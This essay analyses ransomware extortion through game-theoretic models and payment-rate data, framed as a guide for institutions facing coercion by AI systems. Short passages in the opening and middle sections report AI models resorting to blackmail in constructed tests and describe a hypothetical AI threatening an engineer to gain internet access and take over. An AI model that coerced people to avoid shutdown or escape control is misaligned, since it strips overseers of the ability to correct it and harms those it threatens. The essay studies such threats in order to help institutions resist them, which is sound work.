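# What institutional responses to ransomware predict about resisting coercion by AI systems

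## What a coercive demand is, and why ransomware is evidence about AI

Ransomware is malicious software that locks the files on a victim's computers so that criminals can sell the key. The term now also covers attacks in which criminals copy the files and demand money not to publish them. For more than a decade, gangs have made such demands of hospitals, companies, universities and city governments. In each case, someone outside the institution has harmed it, or can, and demands money to stop. Some institutions pay, while others refuse and rebuild from whatever they have left. AI systems may come to make demands of the same form, as tools of criminals or for ends of their own. Institutions that want a policy for such demands have few precedents to learn from, and ransomware is probably the best documented.

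A coercive demand is a demand backed by a threat that the speaker will harm the victim unless the victim complies. Every such threat also includes an assurance, an easily overlooked promise that the harm will not follow if the victim complies. A threat, assurance or refusal is credible when the other side believes the speaker will carry it out, either because doing so is in the speaker's interest or because the speaker can no longer prevent it. A precommitment is a step someone takes in advance that removes the option of giving in later or makes it less attractive.

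### Alice's button

A small example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, puts numbers on these terms. Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and care only about money. Alice has a button that would destroy everything Bob owns, at a cost to herself of $500. She says she will press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. They can end up in four places:

| | Alice holds back | Alice presses |
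|---|---|---|
| Bob pays | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 | Alice $10,500, Bob $0 |
| Bob refuses | Alice $10,000, Bob $10,000 | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 |

Suppose Bob refuses. Alice can carry out her threat and finish with $9,500, or hold back and keep $10,000. Bob won't pay either way, so carrying out the threat would only lose her $500. If the two will never meet again and Bob knows her costs, he should expect her to hold back, so the threat is not credible. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, argued that threats are normally implausible in this way and named four ways to make them credible. The threatener can commit herself irrevocably, stake something she would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational for her, or seem (or be) irrational.

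Suppose Alice commits herself by wiring the button to a timer that only Bob's payment will stop. Bob must now choose between keeping $9,000 and keeping nothing, so he pays. The threat could still work if the button were not certain to go off. Paying costs Bob $1,000, while refusing costs him, on average, $10,000 times the chance that the button goes off. Paying is therefore cheaper whenever that chance is above ten per cent, provided that payment ends the threat.

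Bob's promise to refuse has the same defect as Alice's threat. He may have told everyone that he never pays, but once the timer is running, keeping his word costs him $9,000. Alice can work this out too, so she will expect him to break his promise.

Bob needs a way to lose the option of paying. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) observed that a man can escape extortion by having a court impound his assets, or by breaking the hand he signs checks with. Either step weakens him, which makes him less worth threatening. Schelling's historical example is England, where the law once treated people who bought off pirates on the coast as serious criminals. The pirates depended on people being free to pay, which explains a law that otherwise looks cruel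 to those it bound.

His example there is a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Bob could do the same by posting a bond that he loses if he ever pays Alice. The bond has to exceed $9,000, the amount he saves by giving in. With a smaller bond, he would still be better off paying Alice and losing the bond.

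The device can fail in at least two ways. If Alice learns of the bond only after she starts the timer, Bob loses everything and she loses her $500. The device can also fail if whoever holds the bond is easy to reach. Schelling noted that the seller of the house could seek out the third party and pay him a modest sum to release the buyer from his bet. A board of directors' ban on ransom payments has a similar weakness if the board can meet at short notice and permit one.

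Bob can deter Alice without being certain to refuse. If she must commit to the threat before she knows his answer, she gains $1,000 when he pays and loses $500 when he does not, so the threat is worth making only if the chance that he pays is more than one in three. In the essay, Bob also has his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is sure to press it in reply, a failed threat costs her $2,500, and the chance that he pays must be more than five in seven. By the same arithmetic, an extortionist who loses nothing by carrying out threats can profit even if victims only occasionally pay.

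The top row of the table concerns the assurance. Once Bob has paid, pressing would still cost Alice $500, so he can trust her not to do it, though she could make a second demand tomorrow. That same cost is what makes her threat doubtful. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion in nuclear diplomacy, generalises this into an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps coercers take to make a threat severe and believable also weaken the target's belief that compliance will bring relief. The book applies the idea to WannaCry, a 2017 attack that locked 230,000 computers in 150 countries. The hackers gave victims no reason to think that payment would bring their files back, and after a week only about three hundred had paid. The lack of assurance is a good explanation, though presumably many of the computers held nothing worth the $300 ransom.

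### Threats and offers

Many hard bargains involve no threat. A workable test for coercion is whether refusing leaves the target worse off than if the other party had never approached. Bob is no worse off if he turns down an offer to paint his house for $1,000, but he may be left with nothing if he refuses Alice's demand.

Philosophers have disagreed for decades about what a proposal should be compared with to decide whether it is a threat or an offer. Kiener, in *Coercion*, traces the dispute to Robert Nozick, who in 1969 distinguished what would normally happen from what morally ought to happen. In his best-known case, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morally ought to happen. Nozick judged it a threat, choosing between the two comparisons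 by asking which course of events the slave would prefer. The never-approached test reaches the same verdict more directly, since a slave whose owner had never come near him would face no beatings. It also answers Harry Frankfurt's objection to Nozick, summarised in the ethics handout *Coercion* (2026), that a merchant who raises his prices makes customers worse off than they were but is only making a poorer offer. Under the test, the higher price is still an offer, because a customer who walks out is where he would be if the shop had never opened.

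The test is harder to apply when the victim has come to depend on the other party. If an institution laid off staff because an AI system did their work, and the system then refuses to continue, the institution is worse off than if it had never bought the system. It is hard to say whether such a refusal is a threat or a worse offer.

Ransomware is clearly coercive, but only if we measure the victim's position from before the break-in. Once the files are locked, a working key improves that position, and gangs talk as if they were selling a service. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) describes "customer service" departments that help "clients" to pay. Ransomware also differs from Alice's case in a way that favours the attacker. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, counts a move as a true threat only if carrying it out would leave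 the threatener worse off than holding back. That fits Alice and her $500. A gang loses nothing by leaving files locked, so its threat is easy to believe, and the victim has more reason to doubt its assurance that paying will restore the files.

### How a ransomware case runs

The attackers are usually more than one party. The Record's *Police plan week of LockBit revelations after capturing ‘unprecedented’ intelligence* describes a core group that builds and runs a platform, and hackers known as affiliates who use it to lock or steal a victim's data. LockBit, the group in that story, was among the most prolific, with more than 2,000 victims according to the US Department of Justice's *US and UK disrupt LockBit ransomware variant*. A case starts when an affiliate gets into a network. The victim's staff then find their files locked, or a notice that someone has copied them. The attackers also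 give them a price, a deadline (typically 72 hours) and a way to reply.

Cartwright and colleagues model the bargaining that follows by adapting the economist Reinhard Selten's theory of kidnapping. The criminal decides whether to attack and, if so, demands a ransom D. The victim answers with a counter-offer C, anywhere from nothing to D. The victim then loses the files for good with probability a(1 − C/D), where a, between 0 and 1, is how readily the victim thinks a low bid will provoke the criminal. If a is 0.4, offering half the demand carries a 20 per cent risk. If the files survive this stage, the criminal either takes C and releases them or destroys them, and the police may then catch him. The model leaves out criminals who take the money and release nothing. Cartwright and colleagues acknowledge this omission, which matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to pay.

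A victim's decision about whether to pay soon involves outsiders. Lewis Silkin's *Considering making a ransomware payment* (2024), a law firm's summary of British guidance, lists insurers, police, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and specialist incident-response companies, which insurers often recommend. It also advises victims to keep a record of their decisions on systems the attack has not touched, because a regulator may ask for it. The NCSC and three insurance trade bodies jointly produced the guidance itself, *Guidance for organisations considering payment in ransomware incidents*, to reduce the number and size of ransoms. Lawyers are involved because a payment can be illegal. Guidance from the Counter Ransomware Initiative (CRI), an international coalition, warns that paying may be illegal if the recipient is under sanctions.

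Some victims also hire a negotiator. Schelling thought a negotiator's power often rests on a visible inability to concede, since an agent with full authority to settle can be pushed into conceding. Many victims instead reveal how much the attacker's threat would hurt them. Computer Weekly's *Streisand effect* reports that the researcher Max Smeets analyzed LockBit's negotiations and found companies telling the gang at the outset that they had no backups and were desperate for their data.

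The kind of attack determines what the victim can buy. In an encryption attack, the gang locks the files and sells the key. A victim with good backups may not need the key, and one who buys it quickly finds out whether it works. In data-theft extortion, the gang copies the files and sells a promise not to publish them. Backups don't protect against that threat, and the victim can never confirm that the gang has deleted every copy. Schelling pointed out that some promises are hard to trade in because nobody can observe whether the other side has kept them, and a promise to delete stolen data is a clear example. According to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after victims paid. Many gangs use both methods on the same victim.

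### Two kinds of AI coercion

In AI-run extortion, which has already happened, human criminals use an AI system to do much of the work. The demand, the payment and the people who profit are the same as before, so most of what institutions have learned from ransomware should apply, with adjustments for speed and scale.

An AI's own demand is a coercive demand that an AI system makes for ends its operators did not give it, such as avoiding shutdown. The evidence for such demands comes mainly from constructed tests, and models resorted to blackmail in some of them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* offers an openly speculative case in which an advanced AI tells an engineer to connect it to the internet, and threatens to kill him later if he refuses and it takes over the world another way. This threat has the same weakness as Alice's, because the AI would gain nothing by killing him once it had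 taken over. The threat fails altogether if the engineer can destroy the machine. The essay nonetheless guesses that most people would give in unless they had prepared.

Ransomware bears on such cases because thousands of institutions have faced the choice in practice, rather than in a thought experiment, with real money and sometimes patients at stake. For some of them, the criminals' own records also show the outcome. When British police broke into LockBit's systems in February 2024, they took 2,500 decryption keys, the addresses that received victims' payments and every negotiation chat, according to the agency's statement in *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them* (2024). There is also a precedent for applying lessons from one kind of coercion to another. Cartwright and colleagues took their ransomware models from work on kidnapping, much of it about political hostage-taking,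 and the models transferred because the incentives had the same structure. The numbers from kidnapping did not transfer, and nobody should expect ransomware's payment rates to predict how often people would yield to an AI system.

The two most visible sources are also biased in opposite directions. Gangs' public sites list victims who refused to pay, while Smeets found that the press is more likely to write about victims who paid. For CryptoLocker, an early strain, estimates of the share of victims who paid range from 2 to 40 per cent.

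Ransomware is also limited as evidence because criminals want things that an AI system may not. They want money, and the two sides can bargain over an amount, whereas a demand not to be shut down is much harder to meet halfway. Criminals also want future victims to believe them. In December 2022, after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital, LockBit apologised, handed over the key for free and announced that it had blocked the attacker. The National Crime Agency later found that the affiliate had stayed active and built 127 more attacks. The apology was false, but the gang evidently cared enough about its reputation to make it and give away the key. An AI system with a single demand may have no later victims to reassure.

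## Calculating when refusal is worth its cost

An institution that refuses to pay usually loses more today than it would have by paying. In return it may face smaller demands or fewer attacks later, though much of that benefit goes to other institutions. Two models quantify this tradeoff. The kidnapping model that Cartwright and colleagues adapted from Selten has one gang and one victim, and explains how high a ransom can go. A model by Debabrata Dey and Atanu Lahiri adds a second victim, so that one firm's payment can harm the other.

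### How high a ransom can go

In the kidnapping model, offering C against a demand of D puts the files at risk with probability a(1 − C/D), where a reflects the victim's fear of provoking the gang. W is the most the victim would pay to recover the files, which equals what it would lose if they never came back. G is the gang's cost of helping a victim that pays get a working key. The police catch the gang with probability q, and the model assumes that the victim then gets its money back.

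Such a game is easiest to solve by starting with the last move. If the victim's offer covers G, the gang does better to accept it than to destroy the files. The victim can work this out, so only the risk of provoking the gang stops the victim from offering very little.

Suppose q is zero and the victim considers paying one dollar less than the full demand. It saves the dollar, but the risk of losing the files rises by a/D. Losing them would cost the victim W and spare it the ransom, a net loss of W − D. Paying in full is therefore the better choice as long as a(W − D)/D is at least 1, or in other words as long as D is no more than aW/(1 + a). With some chance of capture, each dollar of ransom costs the victim only 1 − q dollars on average, and the highest demand it will meet in full is

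D* = [a/(1 + a)] × [W/(1 − q)]

Suppose a victim would lose $1 million (W) if its files were destroyed, a is 0.5, and the gang has no chance of being caught. The gang's best demand is a third of W, about $333,000, which the victim pays in full. The gang collects less on average if it demands more. If it demands $500,000, the victim's best response is to offer $250,000. There is then a one in four chance that the gang destroys the files, so it collects $187,500 on average. If it demands $1 million, the victim's best response is to offer nothing.

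It is odd that the gang's best demand depends on a, since destroying the files earns the gang nothing. But if a is zero, the gang has no bargaining power, because the victim knows it will accept whatever it can get. If a is 0.9, the best demand rises to $474,000. Seeming irrational is profitable, as Ellsberg argued, because it makes a low offer dangerous. A gang can get the same effect by refusing to bargain at all. The victim then has to choose between paying the stated price and losing everything, and Cartwright and colleagues expect such a gang to get close to the whole of W. They also mention that a gang could program the risk of destruction into the malware, although they knew of no case.

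Unreliability has the opposite effect. Let b be the chance that the files stay lost even after the victim pays in full, perhaps because the key does not work properly. Payment now buys only a 1 − b chance of recovery, so the best demand shrinks in proportion:

D** = [a/(1 + a)] × [W(1 − b)/(1 − q)]

With b at 20 per cent, the $333,000 demand falls to about $267,000. (The published corollary prints the first fraction upside down, which would make the demand $2.4 million for files worth $1 million. The formula in the proof is right.)

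Both a and b are chances of losing the files, but a applies to victims who hold back and b to victims who pay. A gang therefore profits from a reputation for destroying the files of victims who hold back and returning the files of those who pay. Cartwright and colleagues doubt that a gang can easily build this reputation, since victims who complain online that a gang destroyed their files seldom explain how the bargaining went.

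A gang that never expected to deal with anyone again would have little reason to return files. Restoring them costs it G, and with little chance of capture it has no punishment to avoid. Victims who understood this would pay nothing. The trade survives because gangs also want future victims to pay.

Raising q to 20 per cent raises the best demand to $417,000, but only because the model assumes that victims get the ransom back whenever police make an arrest. If victims never get their money back, the best demand does not depend on q. In either case, a greater chance of arrest makes attacking less attractive.

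### What backups change

Good backups reduce W. Halving W to $500,000 halves the demand to about $167,000, even if the victim never restores a file. *Deterrence, Backup, or Insurance* (Yin, Sarabi and Liu) models a victim that can try to restore its data before deciding whether to pay. When recovery is very expensive, the victim makes no backups and pays the full value of its data. When recovery is cheap, the victim tries to restore and pays only if that fails. The victim spends the most on backups when recovery costs are between these extremes, where it pays at once and uses its backups only to lower the ransom. In the paper's numerical results, insured victims almost stop investing in backups.

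Deterring a gang altogether is harder than lowering the ransom, because W must fall below the level at which an attack is profitable. Suppose G is $100,000, a is 0.5 and there is no chance of capture. The gang then profits only if a third of W exceeds $100,000, which means W must be above $300,000. An institution that cuts its W from $1 million to $500,000 lowers the ransom but remains a target, while a cut from $500,000 to $250,000 makes the attack unprofitable.

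That calculation assumes the gang knows W. A gang inside a network can read the victim's files and estimate W well, but often it has to set one price for a mixed group. Suppose some victims would lose $1 million and others, with better backups, only $200,000. The gang can demand $333,000, which only the badly prepared will pay, or $67,000, which everyone will pay. It earns more from the high price if the badly prepared make up more than a fifth of the group. At that price, the well-prepared institutions refuse and lose whatever their backups did not cover.

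Institutions also have a reason to make too few backups. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) models a victim who pays whenever the ransom is no more than L/b, where L is the potential loss of data and b is the effort put into backups. Doubling the effort halves the highest ransom the victim would pay. But an organisation that expects to pay has no use for extra backups against ransomware, so it makes only as many as ordinary equipment failures justify.

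Laszka and colleagues simulated a hundred identical organisations at different backup costs. When backups were cheap, every organisation made enough out of self-interest to keep the attacker away. When backups cost somewhat more, each organisation cut back and attacks began, though all would have been better off if they had agreed to maintain their backups. When backups were even more expensive, deterring attacks cost more than it was worth, even for the group as a whole. With two groups of victims, attacks shifted towards the group with more to lose, so better backups in universities could lead to more attacks on hospitals.

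All of this concerns encryption attacks, since backups leave the part of W that comes from data-theft extortion untouched.

### When one victim's payment harms another

Dey and Lahiri's *Should We Outlaw Ransomware Payments?* (2021) starts from the complaint that ransoms fund further attacks. It models two identical firms over an unlimited number of periods. In each period, a breached firm either pays a ransom r or refuses and loses a larger amount c. The defiance premium, γ = (c − r)/r, is the extra cost of refusing as a fraction of the ransom. If n firms paid in the last period, each firm's chance of a breach in this one is β(1 + nα), where β is the chance if neither firm paid and α is the proportion by which each payment raises it. Firms weigh a cost in the next period at δ times the same cost today.

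Let α be 2, β be 0.1 and δ be 0.9. Each firm then has a 10 per cent chance of a breach if nobody paid in the previous period, 30 per cent if one firm paid and 50 per cent if both did. One payment therefore causes an average of 0.2 extra breaches at each firm in the next period, or 0.18 (αβδ) after discounting.

If one firm pays a $100,000 ransom and the other firm never pays, each payment leads to an average of 0.18 more payments by the first firm. The expected total is $100,000/(1 − 0.18), or about $122,000, so the first firm should refuse if refusing costs less than that.

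If the other firm also pays when attacked, each ransom leads to 0.18 of a further payment at each firm, and those payments lead to more in the same way. The total, including the original $100,000, is now $100,000/(1 − 0.36), or about $156,000. About $128,000 of this falls on the firm that made the original payment and $28,000 on the other. The $28,000 is the payment externality. A self-interested firm ignores it and pays whenever refusing would cost more than $128,000, but for the two firms together, paying makes sense only when refusing would cost more than $156,000.

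Expressed as defiance premiums, these thresholds are Dey and Lahiri's γ1, γ2 and γ3:

- γ1 = αβδ/(1 − αβδ) = 0.22
- γ2 = αβδ/(1 − 2αβδ) = 0.28
- γ3 = 2αβδ/(1 − 2αβδ) = 0.56

| Cost of refusing a $100,000 ransom | What the firms do if free to choose | Effect of a ban on paying |
|---|---|---|
| Below $122,000 | Neither pays | None |
| $122,000 to $128,000 | One pays and the other refuses | Lowers their combined cost but hurts the payer |
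| $128,000 to $156,000 | Both pay | Helps both |
| Above $156,000 | Both pay | Hurts both |

A ban on paying ransoms helps both firms when each would prefer that neither paid but neither will refuse alone. Suppose refusing costs $140,000. Starting from a period with no breach, each firm's expected future costs are $140,625 if both pay and $126,000 under a ban, so the ban saves each firm about $14,600. If refusing costs $200,000, each firm's expected costs under the ban rise to $180,000, about $39,400 more than if both pay.

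Dey and Lahiri conclude that a general ban is usually too blunt. A government cannot observe a firm's γ, and a firm facing ruin may pay in secret. They prefer to make refusal cheaper by compensating firms that refuse, perhaps only once and on condition that they spend part of the money on better recovery systems. A tax on ransoms would instead make paying more expensive. In the $140,000 example, a 15 per cent tax would be enough to stop both firms paying.

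Their thresholds depend heavily on α, which they do not estimate from data. An α of 2 means one payment triples the risk to both firms. If α were 0.5, a ban would help only when refusing cost less than about $110,000.

The model's treatment of β matters even more. It assumes that attacks continue at the 10 per cent rate forever, even if no victim pays again, but a gang with no income would presumably stop attacking. If a ban eventually halved β, and we count the lower risk from the start, expected costs in the $200,000 case would fall to $90,000, and the ban would save each firm about $50,000 instead of costing it $39,400. Much of the case for a ban therefore depends on whether refusal makes attackers stop, which the model leaves out.

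### More victims, and gangs that set their price

Private incentives can go wrong more badly with many firms than with two. Dey and Lahiri extend the thresholds to any number of firms in the online appendix to a later paper. Suppose there are twenty, and each payment causes 0.018 extra breaches at each of them, a tenth of the earlier figure. The total harm is the same as before, so a ban still helps whenever refusing costs less than $156,000. But the harm is spread over more firms, and each bears so little of the harm from its own payment that all twenty will pay once refusing costs more than about $103,000.

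Real victims also differ in how much they would lose by refusing. If one firm has good backups and another faces ruin, the total cost can be lower when the second firm pays. The appendix suggests a partial ban that exempts victims with very high losses, but gangs would then know whom to attack.

Some victims may have a more selfish reason to refuse. If paying marks a firm as an easy target and adds ten percentage points to its chance of another breach, the threshold below which it refuses out of self-interest rises from $122,000 to about $137,000.

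In the basic model, neither firm can see whether the other has paid, so neither can punish the other for paying. If payments were disclosed, each firm could promise to refuse until the other pays, and to pay every time after that. With the two-firm numbers, this threat keeps both firms refusing as long as refusal costs no more than about $141,000. In the $140,000 example, disclosure would then be enough without a ban, provided both firms believed the threat.

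The fixed ransom is a more serious omission. A gang that knew refusal would cost a victim $200,000 would be unlikely to demand only $100,000. In the 2021 model, it could raise its demand by more than half before either firm stopped paying. Each firm's expected costs would then be about $220,000, and a ban, which did harm at the original ransom, would save each about $40,000. *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks*, the later paper by Dey and Lahiri, analyzes this case in general. If attackers do not adjust their demands, taxes and subsidies can be enough, and a ban is unnecessary. If attackers do adjust, they can respond to a tax by asking for less, which keeps victims paying and may even lead more of them to pay. A ban may then be the only remedy.

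This comparison favors bans too much, because it accounts for gangs' response to a tax but assumes that every victim obeys a ban. In one version of the model, a tax lowers both the ransoms and the total cost even though every victim still pays.

### Why pledges break

The models of payment treat c or W as known to the victim, but an institution that promises in advance never to pay does not yet know it. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit itself never to negotiate with terrorists. In their game, the government first chooses how much to spend on making hostage-taking difficult. The terrorists then attack if they expect to gain, given the chances that the operation fails and that the government concedes.

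A government that pledges not to concede to hostage takers does so before it knows who the hostages will be. In *Terrorism & game theory*, Sandler and Arce (2003) explain that it may regret the pledge if terrorists capture someone important enough, because refusing would then be worse for it than conceding. They cite two governments that had been among the firmest in publicly refusing to concede. The Reagan administration traded arms for hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren seized at Maalot in 1974.

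Ransomware puts institutions in the same position. A board may sincerely decide never to pay because it expects a refusal to cost $140,000, then face an attack that also reaches the backups and raises the cost to $5 million. Bob could set his bond at the right size because he knew exactly what Alice threatened to destroy. A board doesn't know this in advance, so its penalty for paying has to be large enough to deter payment even in the worst attack it can imagine. Otherwise the policy will fail in the case a gang would most like to bring about. Lapan and Sandler considered how the damage to a government's reputation might hold it to its word over repeated incidents. Sandler and Arce suggest firmer restraints, such as a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment for conceding.

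A government also has a reason to refuse that most ransomware victims lack. It is the target every time, so it benefits from its own reputation for refusing. A company attacked once in ten years suffers the losses from refusing, while most of the benefit goes to other potential victims.

### The lottery objection

*Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (Galinkin, 2021) argues that gangs attack whatever they can get into, rather than studying their victims as the analysis so far has assumed. They profit as long as the average attack earns more than it costs. On this view, an individual victim's policy has no effect on whether it is attacked.

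Galinkin estimates that an attempted ransomware attack costs a gang $4,200: $3,000 for the ransomware, $400 for access to machines and $800 for a loader, the small program that installs the ransomware. He takes an average ransom of about $170,000, and assumes that 54 per cent of attacks encrypt data and that the payment rate among those victims is 56 per cent. The gang's average profit is then about $47,000 per attempt. If the payment rate halved, the profit would still be more than $21,000. The rate would have to fall to about 4.6 per cent to eliminate the profit, or to 2.5 per cent if the average ransom were $312,000.

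The same arithmetic applies to better defences. In another game that Cartwright and colleagues analyse, adapted from Lapan and Sandler, a gang gives up only if the chance that an attack fails is at least C/(F + C), where C is the ransom and F is the cost of a failed attempt. If C is $333,000 and F is Galinkin's $4,200, defences would have to stop nearly 99 per cent of attempts before a gang gave up.

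These figures are rough. The 56 per cent comes from a Kaspersky report on consumers, while the ransoms are averages for organisations. More importantly, the $4,200 covers only tools, not the weeks of work that an attack on a large network may take. If each attempt cost $100,000, a gang would need 59 per cent of its encrypted victims to pay to break even, even with an average ransom of $312,000. Refusal is therefore much more effective against expensive, targeted attacks than against cheap, indiscriminate ones. Yin and colleagues thought that targeted attacks were becoming more common.

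The lottery is also an incomplete description. A gang may break in at random, but once inside it can study the victim and set a price, and W then matters as it does in the kidnapping model. Criminals also seem to select targets before the break-in. Galinkin reports that they paid between $70 and $400 for access to a thousand machines, depending on the region, and that American machines were the most expensive. This suggests that buyers expect to make more money in some countries than in others, even if they know nothing about the particular victim. A national law could plausibly change those expectations, but one company's private policy could not.

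### Four conditions for deterrence by refusal

Let p be the gang's estimate of the chance that a particular victim will pay, and let D be the ransom. An attack is worthwhile only if p × D exceeds its cost. A policy of refusal prevents an attack by lowering p until p × D no longer exceeds that cost, which it can do only under four conditions.

An institution's refusal to pay affects p only if the attacker knows about it. Otherwise, p is the average for victims of that kind, even if the institution would never pay.

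The attacker also has to believe that the victim will refuse. A statement made before an attack is weak evidence of what the victim will do once its systems are down. The U.S. policy of making no concessions to kidnappers has had this problem. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, lists practices that made the policy less clear, including private ransoms, concessions by other governments and the arms sales to Iran. When rescuers freed hostages, terrorists elsewhere sometimes assumed that the rescue was a cover story and that somebody had paid.

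Third, the attacker has to choose targets by expected gain. A gang playing Galinkin's lottery does not choose among individual victims, so one institution's refusal cannot turn it away. An attacker who benefits from the harm itself is just as hard to deter. Jenkins notes that kidnappers may want publicity or a political crisis, which they get whether or not anyone concedes. The same problem could arise with an AI system that pursues something other than money.

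The evidence from kidnapping fits these limits. RAND's research in the 1970s found little correlation between governments' negotiating policies and later kidnappings. But a 2016 analysis of incident data by Brandt, George and Sandler, cited by Laszka and colleagues, found that concessions to terrorist kidnappers encouraged substantially more kidnappings. The two findings are compatible, since kidnappers may learn more from the ransoms they collect than from the policies governments announce.

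Finally, the victim has to be able to bear the harm. Lapan and Sandler's no-negotiation policy strictly required defences that defeat every attempt, and no institution connected to the internet can count on those. But an institution can reduce its losses from a successful attack. Suppose an attack costs the gang $100,000 and a is again 0.5. If W is $5 million, the gang can demand about $1.67 million, so it expects to profit if it thinks the chance of payment is above 6 per cent. Hardly any promise to refuse is convincing enough to bring p that low. If W is $400,000, the gang can demand only about $133,000, so it has to think the chance of payment is above 75 per cent.

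## Predicting who will pay, and what payment buys

Published payment rates are the closest available measure of p, the chance that a victim pays. Recent rates range from about one in five to nearly one in two, largely because each publisher counts different victims.

### Whom the payment rates count

Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, publishes the share of its cases each quarter in which the victim pays. *Ransomware payments hit record low* (Paganini, 2025) puts this rate at 28 per cent in early 2024. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports 23 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, and its *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) reports about 20 per cent for the fourth. For the second quarter of 2026, its *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* reports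 a new overall low, without giving the number, and a rate of 15 per cent for data theft alone. Both rates rose slightly in the third quarter. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80 per cent of incidents ended without a payment.

Other publishers report higher figures. The cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis estimated in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) that 28 per cent of victims paid in 2025. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that 69 per cent of ransomware victims did not pay, so 31 per cent did. In *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey for the security company Sophos, 48 per cent of organisations paid after attackers encrypted their data. The most detailed academic study, *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs,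 Cartwright and colleagues, 2025), covers 481 attacks on organisations in Dutch records, of which 119 (24.7 per cent) ended in payment.

| Source | Payment rate | Victims in the count | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware | About 20%, late 2025 | Its own clients | Up, since victims who recover easily may never call. Down, since clients get advice against paying |
| Chainalysis | 28%, 2025 | Traced payments, set against victims that gangs claim | Down, since gangs exaggerate and some payments come to light late |
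| Verizon | 31%, October 2024 to November 2025 | Cases from almost a hundred contributors, including responders, police and insurers | Probably up, since minor cases seldom reach them |
| Sophos | 48%, 2026 survey | Organisations with 100 to 5,000 staff whose data attackers encrypted | Up, since it leaves out attacks that failed to encrypt anything |
| Meurs and colleagues | 24.7%, 2019 to 2023 | Victims who went to the Dutch police or to one response firm | Probably down, since some payers have reasons to avoid the police |

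Sophos has the highest figure partly because it has the narrowest denominator. The survey covered 2,158 organisations attacked in the previous year, but the 48 per cent applies only to the 1,214 whose data was encrypted. About 27 per cent of all 2,158 paid. Among victims with encrypted data, the payment rate rose from 26 per cent in the 2020 survey to 56 per cent in 2024, and has since fallen only to 48. As a share of everyone attacked, payers fell more sharply, from about 39 per cent in the 2024 survey to 25 per cent in 2025 and 27 per cent in 2026, partly because organisations now stop more attacks before encryption.

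That doesn't fully reconcile Sophos with Coveware. Attackers had encrypted data in 68 per cent of Coveware's cases in late 2025, so at most about 29 per cent of those victims paid, even if every payer was among them. The rest of the gap may come from the advice Coveware's clients receive, or from differences between the two groups of victims. An institution that has just lost its files could reasonably estimate a similar victim's chance of paying at anywhere between a fifth and a half.

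Chainalysis's payment rates need the most careful interpretation. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives them as 78.9 per cent for 2022, 72.2 for 2023, 63.8 for 2024 and 28.8 for 2025. Gangs also claimed 50 per cent more victims in 2025 than in 2024. If the rate is payments divided by claimed victims, that rise alone would have cut it from 63.8 to 42.5 per cent, even if the same number of victims had paid. On that assumption, the rise in claimed victims accounts for about 60 per cent of the drop in 2025.

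The claims are also unreliable. Arete, an incident response firm, told Chainalysis that several gangs had reposted old victims or copied them from other gangs' sites. Google Cloud notes that FunkSec's leak site was the busiest around the start of 2025, though many of its entries appeared to be minor website break-ins.

Rates from negotiators avoid this problem, but their samples can be tiny. At GuidePoint, another security company, 50 per cent of negotiation clients paid in the third quarter of 2025, and just under 21 per cent paid a year later. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, points out that the second figure represents about six of 29 clients. If three more had paid, the rate would have been 31 per cent.

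Coveware's payment rate might also fall because more of its clients are large companies, which it finds pay less readily than smaller ones. But between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, the rate fell even though the median client size dropped from 362 employees to 200.

### What separates payers from refusers

We can learn more about particular victims from the Dutch study because it has details of each case. Meurs and colleagues combined police files with a response firm's records, then removed duplicates, failed attacks and attacks on individuals. They divided each case into stages, including whether the gang was open to negotiation, whether the victim replied, whether the gang offered a discount and whether the victim paid. For each of these, they ran a probit regression, which estimates how much each of several factors changes the chance of a yes-or-no outcome.

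Usable backups made the clearest difference. By the study's estimate (a coefficient of −2.47), fully recoverable backups would cut a victim's chance of paying from 50 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, but even at the weak end of the 95 per cent range implied by its p-value, the chance would fall to about 18 per cent. This fits the kidnapping model, in which good backups lower W.

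Backups that only partly worked had no statistically significant effect on whether victims paid. Meurs and colleagues conclude that partial backups are no better than none, but their data are too imprecise to show this. By the same calculation, a victim otherwise equally likely to pay or refuse could have anywhere from a 1 to a 72 per cent chance of paying with partial backups, so they may well help some victims. Still, a board that assumes its backups will work has reason to test them, because many backups in the records had failed. Attackers often look for backups and delete them first.

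Critics have long accused insurers of encouraging ransom payments. The study found no evidence that insured victims paid more often, and suggests this is because policies may cover lost business as well as ransoms, which makes both paying and refusing cheaper. But the range is even wider for this result, from about 12 to 92 per cent for the same evenly balanced victim, so it rules out very little.

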